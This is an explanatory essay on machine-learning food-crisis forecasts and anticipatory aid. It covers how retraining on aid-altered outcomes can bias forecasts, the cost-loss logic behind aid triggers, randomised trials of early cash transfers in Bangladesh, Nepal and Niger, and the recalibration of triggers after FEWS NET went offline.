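People who score a forecast can ask whether aid changed the outcome, but training a machine-learning model usually involves no such check. Developers supply thousands of past cases, each of which links conditions such as rainfall and food prices to a recorded outcome, called the label. Software then adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If a district received aid during a drought and stayed out of crisis, its record pairs the drought with the label "no crisis". From enough records like that, a model will learn that droughts there do little harm.

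A forecast of "no crisis" will be correct as long as the aid keeps coming. It becomes a problem when an agency takes it as a reason to stop sending the aid that was preventing one.

### What do the models predict?

Early models mostly estimated the present. Lentz and colleagues' 2019 model for Malawi was trained on 2011 data and estimated how well people were eating in 2013. In 2020, Andrée and colleagues at the World Bank tried to forecast when areas would move into the more dangerous phases. *On the forecastability of food insecurity* (Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on WFP's daily phone surveys to predict diets up to 30 days ahead.

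Recent models forecast further ahead. In *Predicting Food‐Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*, Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) predicted FEWS NET's phases in Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia. In *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition*, Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 3.6 million arm measurements of Kenyan children. Machefer and colleagues built the largest open data set, covering 80 countries from 2007 to 2024.

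| Model | Label | Is aid an input? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foini and colleagues, six countries | Share of people with poor or borderline diets | No | 30 days ahead, explained 72% of the variation in Yemen and 47% in Syria; repeating the last measurement explained 65% and 31%, and did better than the model in the other four countries |
| Busker and colleagues, Horn of Africa | FEWS NET's current phase | Yes, as FEWS NET's mark for areas that would be worse without aid | Three months ahead, caught 20% of 96 new crises in herding areas and none of 35 in crop-farming areas |
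| Constenla-Villoslada and colleagues, Kenya | Measured share of young children with acute malnutrition | None named; inputs include satellite, conflict and price data | Three months ahead, caught 40% of cases where the share passed 15%; 32% of its alerts were right |
| Machefer and colleagues, 80 countries | Phase 3 or worse, according to the IPC or FEWS NET | No | Three months ahead, the best version beat repeating the last phase; Phase 4 was too rare to predict reliably |

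All of these labels include the effects of aid. IPC and FEWS NET phases do so by design. Families in phone surveys may also be eating rations, and measured children may have been in feeding programmes. Measuring children directly avoids the errors committees make when they assign phases, but it doesn't show what the children would have weighed without aid.

Busker and colleagues' work is a partial exception because it uses FEWS NET's mark, which could help a model tell a secure Phase 2 district from one that only food aid keeps in Phase 2. But the label is still the phase with aid, and a yes-or-no mark doesn't show how much food arrived or whether more is coming.

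Each crisis that aid prevents also leaves a model with one fewer crisis to learn from. Machefer and colleagues found that their model's scores depended heavily on how common crises were. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored close to 1 in Yemen and South Sudan but only 0.43 in Nigeria, despite more than 11,000 test cases there. If agencies became very good at preventing emergencies, developers would have few examples left to train a model to predict them.

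Food Tank's *Seeing the signs* (2025) describes a model deployed in Somalia and Yemen that identifies past crisis conditions with about 80 percent accuracy. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated system that updates its forecasts for 43 countries every week. It gives the chances of Crisis, Emergency and Famine 90 days ahead and archives each forecast so that anyone can check it against the later IPC outcome. If developers adjust such a model to match those outcomes, they will also adjust it to the effects of any aid the forecasts brought.

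### When retraining switches off the aid

Suppose drought threatens a group of similar districts every season. Without aid, 60 percent of them reach crisis, and with aid 20 percent do. Donors release money whenever a model forecasts a crisis rate of 30 percent or more. After each season, the developers retrain the model on the outcomes.

| Season | Forecast crisis rate | Does aid come? | Actual crisis rate |
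|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | No | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | No | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | Yes | 20% |

The cycle then repeats forever. Every forecast misses by 40 percentage points, and the crisis rate averages 40 percent, twice what it would be if aid came every season. The developers follow the usual practice of correcting the model after each season using the latest evidence, but each correction makes the next forecast wrong.

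They could train on the whole archive instead of just the latest season. Machefer and colleagues tested their models this way, using a training set that grew over time. In the example, the average of all past seasons falls slowly, so the forecasts are 60, 40, 33, 30 and 28 percent. Aid comes for four seasons in a row, then stops for one. After that it stops every fourth season, and the crisis rate averages 30 percent. This is better than 40 percent, but the longer run of good seasons might convince donors that the danger had passed.

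Real models use many inputs, and aid rarely works this neatly. The example still shows that combining a trigger with a retrained model is risky, because a small change in the forecast can move all the money at once.

### An accurate forecast with too many crises

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when retraining settles down. They start with the data that appear once a model is in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the set of cases that people will then observe, including any effect of the model's own predictions. The model's average error on those cases is its *performative risk*:

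PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the chosen measure of error, such as the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and E means the average.

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that appear when people use it, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected error on the data that appear when people use it. A stable model may not be optimal, because using another model might produce data that are easier to predict.

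Repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable model if three conditions hold:

- The error measure is smooth, so that its slope doesn't change abruptly. The number β limits how fast the slope can change.
- The error measure curves upwards like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The number γ is the least amount of curvature.
- The data don't react too strongly to the model. If ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model, then ε must be less than γ/β.

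When these conditions hold, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. In one of their examples, which has a hard threshold like the trigger above, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. Retraining therefore settles if raising the forecast by one percentage point changes the crisis rate by less than one point.

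Now suppose that donors have no trigger and send aid in proportion to the predicted risk p. With no aid, 60 percent of districts reach crisis, and with full aid 20 percent do, so the crisis rate is 0.6 − 0.4p. Each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the crisis rate by 0.4 points, which meets the condition. A model trained on data from before the aid forecasts 60 percent, and 36 percent of districts reach crisis. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 36 percent, donors send less aid, and the crisis rate rises to 46 percent. The next forecasts are 46, 42 and 43 percent. The forecast then stays at 43 percent because it leads to a crisis rate of 43 percent.

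Retraining has produced the one forecast that brings just enough aid for it to come true. It is excellent by the usual standards because it is correct on average every season, but full aid would have cut the crisis rate to 20 percent.

Choosing the performatively optimal forecast barely helps. The performative risk here is 0.6 − 1.6p + 1.8p², which is lowest at p = 0.44, when the crisis rate is 42 percent. A forecast of 100 percent would bring full aid and cut the number of crises by about half, but its squared error would be 0.8 instead of about 0.24. An evaluator who judged the model only by its error would therefore reject the forecast that prevented the most crises.

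The small improvement from 43 to 42 percent occurs because crises are already in the minority. Squared error is lowest when outcomes are nearly certain, so a little extra aid makes outcomes easier to predict. When crises are in the majority, less aid makes them easier to predict. If 90 percent of districts would reach crisis without aid and 70 percent with full aid, retraining settles at a forecast of 75 percent. The forecast that minimises squared error is 71 percent, which brings less aid and raises the crisis rate to 76 percent. Anyone who wants fewer crises therefore has to aim for that directly rather than rely on accuracy.

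The optimum is also much harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once, but to show that it is optimal they have to know how the world would respond to every other model. They also note that the basic theory assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first they had seen. That assumption doesn't hold for donors, who remember earlier forecasts.

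Better retraining methods don't change where the forecast settles. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds can make retraining settle in more cases, and faster. That would remove some of the swings, but in the example with proportional aid, the forecast would still settle at 43 percent.

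### Do outcomes simply make models better?

Swanson and colleagues, writing for the think tank CSIS, say that the outcomes of early responses create "vital information feedback loops to continuously improve models". Many people who work with data would agree, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe repeated retraining as the standard remedy for any change in the data.

In the example with proportional aid, the claim is true only of accuracy. The gap between the forecast and the crisis rate shrinks from 24 percentage points to zero, but over the same rounds the crisis rate rises from 36 to 43 percent. A developer who tracked only the error would miss that more districts were going hungry. In the trigger example, the claim isn't true even of accuracy.

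Feedback is more useful where aid can't alter the outcome. A rainfall model can safely learn from last season's rain, and a satellite model that maps crops can learn from field visits. Malawi's insurer could have learned what kind of maize farmers were planting without waiting for a failed payout. Hunger outcomes can also improve a model if someone has recorded what aid arrived and can estimate what it changed. CSIS, whose report Google.org funded, calls for sustained data collection but presents feedback as a benefit without qualification.

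### Has anyone seen this in a real hunger system?

None of these studies of hunger models measured the full loop in live use, in which a forecast guides aid, the aid affects the outcome, and a model retrained on that outcome changes the next round of aid. Most of their results come from tests on past data. The evidence about this loop comes from mathematics, simulations and medicine.

Even the simulations only partly match humanitarian aid. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on credit records, using simulated loan applicants who changed details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. This gaming didn't change their chances of repaying, whereas aid changes the outcome itself. Boeken and colleagues come closer with a simulated alarm that leads someone to act, which prevents nearly all the bad outcomes. When they retrain the alarm on those improved outcomes, it underestimates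 the danger and bad outcomes rise again.

Their simulation was inspired by a real medical case, in which a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors had been giving these patients intensive care because they were at higher risk. The case shows that successful treatment can mislead a model in practice, but it isn't a full feedback loop, because the doctors had chosen the treatment without the model's help.

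The same problem may be present in the hunger data. A model by Busker and colleagues missed the surge of hunger in Ethiopia's Tigray region after war broke out in November 2020, even though conflict records showed the fighting three months before the phases rose. They suggest this was because the training data contained no conflict that large. They add that hunger fell after some large attacks in the data, including the Mogadishu bombings of October 2017. Somalia was receiving a great deal of aid that year, so aid may have helped hide the link between violence and hunger. Nobody has tested this, and large conflicts may simply be too rare for a model to learn from.

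The model also tended to underestimate hunger in areas that reached Phase 4. We'd expect this if aid had kept many similar areas out of Phase 4, but we'd also expect it even if aid had no effect, because models trained to reduce average error often make predictions that are less extreme than the actual outcomes.

The full loop may still be weak because agencies rely mainly on FEWS NET and the IPC, not on machine-learned forecasts. But a model can learn from altered outcomes even if no one acts on its predictions. If a human analyst's warning brings aid to a district, the aid changes the outcome that later models will use as a training label.

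### What would correct it?

The simplest response is to stop retraining. In the trigger example, a model that kept forecasting 60 percent would bring aid every season. But hunger models go out of date quickly. Constenla-Villoslada and colleagues argue that shocks change the causes of malnutrition faster than occasional surveys can track, and they train their model only on the latest 36 months. It explained 53 percent of the variation in child malnutrition one month ahead, whereas earlier models that relied on infrequent surveys explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation even in current malnutrition. The comparison is rough because those models covered other places, but it suggests a difficult choice between old labels and recent ones that aid has just changed.

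Developers could add aid to the data, but they would need to know how much reached each district and when, and these records are often incomplete, as Chungmann Kim found in Afghanistan. Even complete records wouldn't be enough, because agencies send the most food to the hungriest places. A model could therefore associate aid with hunger and wrongly predict that less aid would mean less hunger.

Machefer and colleagues' results show that a useful predictor of crisis may not be a cause. The local level of food prices was their model's most important input, but they detected no effect of it on the chance of crisis three months later. Acute conflict was among the least important inputs but did have an effect. Rainfall both helped the model predict crises and affected their likelihood, with an unusually severe shortage of rain raising the chance of crisis by an estimated 1.9 percentage points.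 They warn that these estimates are only moderately robust to unmeasured causes.

So a model that predicts hunger well may be useless for estimating what would happen if aid stopped. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* makes the general point that "what-if" runs are usable only if the model reflects cause and effect. Little is known about cause and effect in aid, as Cerdà-Bautista and colleagues found when they studied cash payments in the Horn of Africa.

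A bolder choice is to train the model to predict the outcome without aid. In both examples it would forecast 60 percent every season, however well the aid worked. Donors would have to accept a forecast that looked too high whenever they acted on it, by 40 points in the trigger example and 24 in the example with proportional aid. Developers would also need a source of labels, since nobody observes the outcome without aid in places where aid arrives. The easiest source to use is FEWS NET's mark for aid. Developers could record each marked area as one phase worse than its colour on the map, much as Krishnamurthy Reddiar did when scoring forecasts. The model would then learn the analysts' opinions about aid, including their mistakes.

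The model could also keep prompting aid that people no longer need. Suppose irrigation cuts a district's real risk of crisis from 60 to 15 percent. If aid still comes every season, the records will contain few crises, just as they did before, so the model can't detect the drop in risk. Detecting it would require leaving some districts without early aid.

Agencies could do this by delaying aid to a few randomly chosen districts, as described earlier. If 5 of every 100 flagged districts waited, the example's rates imply three crises among them each season instead of one. Those two extra crises would do real harm, and a model can learn very little from five cases a season. Collecting 50 cases would take ten seasons, and farming and markets might have changed by then.

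Boeken and colleagues propose a correction that may not require withholding aid. They call the distortion "performative bias", the gap between the risk recorded while a forecasting system is in use and the risk there would have been without it. Their correction builds on the method described earlier, in which officials, before seeing the forecast, write down how much aid they would send. Researchers then estimate how often districts would reach crisis with that much aid, and train the new model on those estimates.

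Suppose that in a certain kind of drought, 20 percent of districts that get a large delivery reach crisis, compared with 50 percent of those that get a small one. If officials without a forecast would have sent large deliveries to a third of the districts and small ones to the rest, 40 percent of districts would have reached crisis. The model should therefore learn a rate of 40 percent, even if officials using the system sent large deliveries to nearly every district and the recorded rate was close to 20 percent.

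The correction has the same limits as the method it builds on, and it estimates the outcome without the *forecast*, not the outcome without aid. The same method can also correct for some kinds of missing outcomes, which matters when war keeps surveyors out. But Boeken and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, which no one will know for a real famine.

### Keeping analysts in charge

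*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, *Nature Food*, 2026) warns aid agencies not to replace analysts with models to save money. It recommends using AI to improve forecasts where data are plentiful, as with climate models and satellite images. Where data are patchy and come from many sources, it recommends using AI to gather information on prices and livelihoods faster, and leaving the judgment to people. An analyst should review every forecast before its release and be accountable for the result.

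Their main worries are scarce data, new kinds of crisis, and reports that armed groups have manipulated. University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises* describes one of their examples, from East Africa in 2022. Some households were in the worst phase of hunger, but the representative survey data didn't show it. Analysts recognised the weaknesses of the hunger scale and also looked at household debts, livestock sales and the animals' condition. Anderson says the crisis would otherwise have been discovered much later. A model trained on the survey results would have learned to underestimate these households' hunger.

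Two of these fifteen researchers, Dave English and Tim Hoffine, have a stake in the advice because they work for FEWS NET, whose analysts AI might replace. But the fifteen also include Machefer and her colleague Michele Meroni, who helped build the largest of the hunger models, so the advice doesn't come only from people with reason to distrust machine learning.

Analyst review would help with aid-altered outcomes if the analysts knew to look for them. When a model's forecast for a district falls from 60 to 20 percent, an analyst can ask whether the rains have improved or food aid has been arriving. The model may have no data on the aid. But an analyst who sees only a run of quiet seasons could make the same mistake as the model, and a busy one may approve whatever the software produces. FEWS NET's planned database of past assumptions would make the review easier if it included the amount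 of aid assumed in each forecast.

According to WorldPop's *Experts call for "human-in-the-loop" AI to safeguard global food security*, the *Nature Food* group also wants developers to number each version of a model and independent auditors to approve it. With version records, developers could look for the loop directly by keeping an old version running privately beside the retrained one and comparing their forecasts each season. If the new version predicted much less danger than the old one only in places that had received aid, and no change in weather, prices or fighting explained the difference, someone should check those places before cutting their rations.

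## Does acting on a forecast leave people better off?

An accurate forecast does little good if the money it triggers arrives too late, goes to the wrong people or would have helped just as much two months later. Researchers can check this more easily for anticipatory action than for ordinary relief, because the plan sets in advance which forecast triggers payment and who receives it. They have used this to run several randomised trials.

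### How do agencies build a trigger?

Seyffer and colleagues describe three African schemes whose triggers all use hunger projections but combine them with other information in different ways.

In June 2020, the UN's humanitarian office released money for Somalia because projected hunger had passed a preset threshold. Covid-19, desert locusts and flooding had raised the projections. A trigger based only on low rainfall would have missed that crisis, since excess rain was one of the causes.

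Ethiopia's drought plan, piloted in 2020–21, combined FEWS NET and IPC projections with seasonal rainfall forecasts. It allowed a payment only if projected hunger passed a set threshold and drought was one of the causes, so a rise in hunger due to war alone wouldn't have qualified.

The Red Cross's 2024 protocol for Somalia requires two numbers to pass their thresholds. One is a forecast of the Standardized Precipitation Index, which compares twelve months of rainfall with the local norm. The other is an index of FEWS NET's projected food insecurity phases, weighted by population. According to Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*, the designers wanted the protocol to respond to droughts that would harm people, not just to dry weather.

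Requiring both conditions makes false alarms rarer but missed alarms more common. Suppose 20 of every 100 seasons bring a crisis, and each measure alone flags 16 of those 20 seasons and 16 of the 80 quiet ones. If the two measures make their mistakes independently, the results look like this:

| Money goes out when | Crises caught, of 20 | Payments in quiet seasons, of 80 | Share of payments followed by a crisis |
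|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen measure passes | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Both pass | About 13 | About 3 | 80% |
| Either passes | About 19 | About 29 | 40% |

The real gain from the second condition is probably smaller, because FEWS NET's analysts build rainfall forecasts into their hunger projections. When the rainfall forecast is wrong, the hunger projection will often be wrong too.

The size of the area a trigger covers also matters. Seyffer and colleagues found that projections for the same season were too high in some Somali districts and too low in others, and they recommend district triggers over a single national one.

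Hunger is also a late sign of drought. Veness, Balfour and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 experts during the Horn of Africa drought of 2020–24, and argue in *Humanitarian management of drought needs better water security data* that early warning systems give too little weight to water. In Somalia's Baidoa district, the rains fell short first, and later the vegetation dried out, people left home and prices rose. A trigger that tracked wells and water prices might release money in time to repair boreholes, but few places in the region routinely collect those data.

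### How likely should a crisis be before anyone pays?

Acting on a forecast costs money whether or not the crisis comes. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting prevents if the crisis comes, and p the chance that it comes. On average, acting prevents a loss of p × L, so it is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Under the cost-loss rule, agencies should act whenever the chance of a crisis is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If acting costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 100, they should act when the chance is above 20 percent. The preventable loss may be much less than the total harm the crisis would do.

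At a threshold of 20 percent, the agency could act in vain nearly four times out of five and still be right to act. But "in vain" is a little harsh, because a poor family that gets cash before a drought that never comes can still buy food or pay off a debt. If V is the value of the money to people in that case, the average benefit of acting is p × L + (1 − p) × V, and the rule becomes

p > (C − V)/(L − V)

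If V is 12, the threshold falls to (20 − 12)/(100 − 12), or about 9 percent. If V were 20, the threshold would be zero and the forecast would no longer matter, which would be an argument for giving poor families cash every year rather than for early warning.

Both calculations assume that the alternative is to do nothing, but donors often send aid later. Suppose they would wait for the crisis to begin, then spend the same 20 and prevent a loss of 70. Acting early then gains only 30 more than waiting if the crisis comes. If it doesn't come, acting early still loses 8, because donors who waited would have spent nothing. The threshold is therefore 8/(8 + 30), or about 21 percent. The more dependable the late response, the surer forecasters need to be before an early payment makes sense. In southern Somalia in 2011, where little could be expected from a late response, a much less certain forecast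 would have been enough to justify paying early.

Hunger projections don't have to be very accurate to meet these thresholds. In Somalia, fewer than half of the projections of Phase 3 or Phase 4 matched the later assessment, but a forecast that is right 40 percent of the time meets every threshold so far. The chance of a crisis without aid may also be higher than the share of projections that matched. Seyffer and colleagues reasonably doubt that anticipatory action explains much of the overestimation in Somalia, because there was so little of it, but ordinary relief was far larger and could also have averted some of the forecast crises.

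### When "no regrets" goes wrong

The cost-loss rule supports "no regrets" programmes as long as a payment made now doesn't use up money needed for a worse crisis later, which may happen when the budget is fixed.

A fund with enough money for only one payment should sometimes wait, even when a forecast is above the threshold for paying. Suppose the fund has 20 left, enough for one payment, and the forecast gives a 15 percent chance of crisis, above the 9 percent threshold. Paying now would bring an average benefit of about 25. But there is an even chance of a much stronger warning next season, with a 60 percent chance of crisis, and paying then would bring an average benefit of about 65. If no such warning comes, the fund still has its 20. Keeping the money is therefore worth about 42 on average, compared with about 25 for paying now.

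The rule still works if C is the value of the best other use of the money instead of the amount spent. Increasing C from 20 to 42 raises the threshold from 9 percent to about 35 percent. An agency that assumes it will never regret a payment will spend its money on the first few weak warnings.

"No regrets" also fails when preparing for a crisis does harm if the crisis doesn't come. In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026), of the aid organisation Mercy Corps, describe Somali herders who knew in 2021 that drought was forecast but hesitated to act. Selling animals early would have meant a loss if the rains improved, and moving could have exposed their families to violence. If a needless action leaves people worse off by 10, V is −10 and the threshold rises to 27 percent. Giving herders cash is safer in this respect than telling them to sell, because it leaves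 the decision to them.

### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

The Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh flooded severely in July 2020. The UN had agreed to start preparations when models showed more than a 50 percent chance that the river's flow would pass a level expected about once in five years, and to release money once the water was forecast to rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level. WFP then sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, to each of 23,434 poor households by phone. On average, the money arrived a week before the local flood peak. In 2019, CERF-funded cash reached people 100 days after the peak of that year's severe flood.

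*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,803 households on the payment list with 2,235 that missed out. Households were not assigned to the two groups at random. WFP was in a hurry and used only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households without a working bKash account got nothing. The researchers surveyed both groups by phone 10 to 12 weeks later.

| | Households without the payment | Effect of the payment |
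|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | +4 percentage points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Prepared for the flood in any way | 53% | +6 percentage points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 percentage points |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | −3 percentage points |

Adults ate no better by a statistically significant margin, and the payment didn't clearly reduce the amount people borrowed or the interest they paid.

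In a smaller survey five months after the flood, households that had been sent the money were 62 percent less likely to recall an adult going a whole day without eating during the flood. Among the other households, 29 percent recalled such a day. People may not remember that period accurately. The estimate has also changed a lot since the 2021 draft, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, which gave a reduction of 36 percent. That draft reported better adult diets and less costly borrowing as well, but neither result is statistically significant in the published version.

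The comparison depends on bKash users being otherwise like their neighbours. The two groups were similar in most of the ways the researchers could check, but bKash users were slightly better educated, and nobody had recorded wealth before the flood. Among people with no schooling, the gains in welfare were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

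The payment may also have worked partly as a warning. Only 60 percent of unpaid households said they had received any early warning, and paid households were slightly more likely to report one. A family that unexpectedly receives money in the flood season may guess that a flood is coming and move its livestock. The study can't separate the effect of the cash from the effect of the warning, which matters because sending a warning by text message would be much cheaper.

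The study compares people who received cash with people who did not. It is good evidence that money helps people in a flood, but the same money might have helped as much if it had arrived later.

### The same cash, sooner or later

To measure the effect of paying people earlier, researchers have to give two groups the same amount and vary only the date. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues did this in Nepal in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024 by randomly choosing which villages WFP would pay first (*Fast Action for Floods*, 2025).

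| | Nepal | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
| Households in the first survey | 2,212 | 4,721 |
| Payment | $115 | $41 |
| Early group paid | From two days after the flood peak | From two days before the peak |
| Later group paid | About six weeks after the peak | About a month after the peak |

In Nepal, the forecast triggered the payments, but even the early group received them after the flood had peaked. That half of the trial therefore tests fast relief, and only the Bangladeshi half tests payment before the peak.

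The researchers surveyed both groups before the later group had been paid, and twice afterwards. The first survey measures the effect of having cash at all. The other two measure the effect of having had it sooner. These are the averages for the two countries:

| Survey | Food consumption score (average about 47) | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the early group has cash | 1.1 points higher (p = 0.06) | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
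| Both groups have cash | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Three months after the flood peak in Bangladesh, eight in Nepal | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The food score counts how often a family eats different kinds of food, and gives more weight to nutritious ones. A gain of 1.1 points is small, though it partly reflects families eating more meat. The early group was also less likely to take measures such as skipping meals, and had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. In Bangladesh, the early group had saved $3 more and borrowed $9 less than the group still waiting. Three months after the flood, it was still cutting back on food slightly less, the only sign of a lasting benefit in the main food and wellbeing measures.

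Equal results in the second survey could mean that the cash was still helping both groups, or that it was helping neither. A third group in Bangladesh, which waited two months for its money, helps to show which is true. In mid-August, before this group was paid, the early group's food score was 2.25 points higher than theirs, so the early cash was still helping about six weeks after it arrived. The recently paid group's score was only about 1.1 points higher than the unpaid group's, which could be due to chance. Receiving cash at all accounts for about half of the early group's lead over the unpaid group. The other half, its lead over the recently paid group, was too small to be statistically significant.

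Christian and colleagues call the early benefit a pure gain, because the early group was ahead at first and never measurably behind. Humphrey and Kurtz read the same results more cautiously and suggest the overall gain may be "modest at best". The cautious reading seems to me a better guide to the size of the gain, but a month of eating better and worrying less still matters. With only three surveys, the later group could also have been ahead for a while between two of them without anyone noticing.

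The trial does not measure the main drawback of acting early. WFP chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, whereas in ordinary relief, workers can see whose homes are under water before they choose. The trial also took place only where a flood came. It therefore helps to estimate what early payment adds in a crisis (30 in the earlier example), but not how often agencies pay when no flood follows or how much good those payments do.

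### Do droughts give the same result?

Drought is more closely related to famine than flooding is, and drought forecasts are harder to act on. A flood forecast can be very accurate five days ahead, while a hunger projection may be made eight months ahead.

Niger's government bases drought aid on an index of how much water crops received, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. It pays when the index falls 10 percent below its long-term median at the end of the growing season, which brings help three to five months earlier than usual. The index resembles the measure that misled Malawi's insurer, so it could fail in the same way if farmers changed their crops.

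*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the Nigerien scheme. Some households got large payments before the lean season, when food from the last harvest runs low. Others got the usual aid during the lean season, or smaller payments throughout the year. Over the months before and during the lean season, the large early payments improved people's welfare more than the usual aid did. This advantage disappeared after the lean season, and the timing made no detectable difference to how people earned their living.

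The slides *Le plus tôt, le mieux?* show that the group paid early ate better before the lean season, but the group receiving the usual aid ate better during it. The early gain tended to be larger, so early payment was still better overall. A survey taken only during the lean season would have made the usual aid look better, and one taken only before it would have overstated the benefit of paying early.

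Larger payments may help households protect themselves before a flood, which late aid can't do. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) compared 725 households in northeast Nigeria paid before a flood with 725 paid afterwards. The payment was $400, almost ten times as much as in the Bangladeshi trial. Early payment made no significant difference to spending on food or other goods in the short term, but households paid early took more steps to protect themselves. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation involved in the trial, reports that they also invested more in productive assets.

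The payment schedule matters too. Humphrey and Kurtz describe an FAO trial in Somalia that gave families $210 before a forecast drought, either all at once or in three monthly payments. Both schedules improved food security, but only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses. A herder may need to buy a whole season's fodder at once, which a monthly payment of $70 won't cover.

Humphrey and Kurtz conclude that early payments are most likely to protect livelihoods when the threat is severe, the payment is large and people can put it to good use in time. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparing trials in different countries. The Nigerian payment was larger than the Bangladeshi one, but the people, the threat and the local conflict also differed. Neither the Nigerian trial nor a similar Mongolian study followed families long enough to see whether the protected assets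 raised their later incomes.

More food also doesn't guarantee healthier children. In another trial in Niger, which didn't use a forecast, families received the same total cash over six months instead of four, starting earlier. According to *Findings from a cluster randomised trial of unconditional cash transfers in Niger*, their food security improved for a while, but their children were no better nourished at the end. Child malnutrition stayed high, probably because disease was getting worse, and the researchers suggest tackling malaria alongside cash and food aid. Neither flood evaluation measured child malnutrition or deaths, so we can't tell from them how many lives early cash saves.

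*Cash, Crops and Climate* (Baliki, 2026), a trial in Chad registered in August, will provide more evidence on drought. It will vary the timing of payments while keeping the total the same, and will also test combining cash with help for farming.

### Does a dollar spent early save seven?

Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* cites FAO figures from 2025 that range from 1.36 in El Salvador to 2.98 in Honduras, which appear to be dollars of benefit per dollar spent on anticipatory action. Both are less than half of the best case that supporters often cite, in which a dollar spent early saves seven.

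The word "saves" can also mislead donors into expecting to spend less. These ratios generally count losses that families avoid, such as dead goats and ruined crops, and donors don't get that money back.

The ratio depends heavily on what early aid is compared with. Take the earlier example, in which early aid costs 20, prevents a loss of 100 in a crisis, and is worth 12 if no crisis comes. Late aid also costs 20 but prevents a loss of only 70. If the chance of a crisis is 40 percent, the same programme gives three different answers:

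| Comparison | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Early aid against no aid, counting only the seasons with a crisis | $5.00 |
| Early aid against no aid, counting every payment | $2.36 |
| Early aid against late aid, counting every payment | $1.60 for each extra dollar |

The last row is lower because those who wait pay only when there is a crisis. They spend 8 on average instead of 20, and still prevent much of the harm. *Cost effectiveness of anticipatory action* (De Brauw, 2025) also compares acting early with ordinary aid after a shock. The second row is the fairer comparison where late aid wouldn't come at all.

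The flood trials give little support to the claim that a dollar spent on early rather than late aid saves seven. In Bangladesh, it would mean that paying each household $41 one month sooner left it about $290 better off. Christian and colleagues found no lasting difference in assets, savings or borrowing, and a gain that large would have been hard to miss. Early payment could still save more in a severe drought, where a family can lose its whole herd. Humphrey and Kurtz say that researchers need better data on whether early aid costs more than late aid before anyone can judge its value for money. Until then, the seven-to-one claim is unproven, and donors who were promised it may be disappointed by two to one, even though that would be a good return.

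### What if the trigger's data source changes?

The Red Cross trigger in Somalia fired in January 2025, just as the American aid freeze took FEWS NET offline. The Red Cross and its partners had to decide quickly whether IPC projections could replace FEWS NET's. FEWS NET and IPC assessments of current hunger in Somalia from 2017 to 2025 were almost identical on average, but that similarity alone did not show that the swap was safe.

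Triggers use projections, and FEWS NET's projections differ from the IPC's. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET placed 20 to 30 percent of the projected months in Phase 4 or worse, while the IPC placed at most 10 percent there. Each projection covers about four months, so over nine years a trigger set at Phase 4 could have fired roughly five to eight times in such a district using FEWS NET data, but no more than about three times using IPC data.

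Switching to the IPC without changing the threshold would therefore make payments rarer, even if the droughts were just as bad. Switching from the IPC to FEWS NET could empty a fund that had budgeted for three payments. Neither source is clearly better, since both were right in a little under two-thirds of cases. Using FEWS NET's data would have led to more unnecessary payments if its severe projections were too pessimistic, while using the IPC's would have led to more missed crises if its projections were too mild.

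Seyffer and colleagues advise agencies to recalibrate the trigger whenever they change the source. Agencies could look for an IPC threshold that would have released money in the same past droughts as the old trigger. That is hard with whole phases, because the next step down from Phase 4 is Phase 3, which is much more common. An index weighted by population, like the one in the Red Cross protocol, allows smaller adjustments. But agencies have only a few major droughts since 2017 to calibrate it on, and a threshold that fits them all could still fail in the next one.

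Agencies also need to decide what happens when there is no projection. If a plan requires two conditions and the data for one disappear, no money can go out, however dry it gets. The plan could name a backup source in advance, with its own tested threshold, or let the drought forecast release a smaller payment by itself. FEWS NET stopped reporting on Somalia again in August 2026, so the country has needed such a rule more than once.

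## Should aid go where need is greatest or where it helps most?

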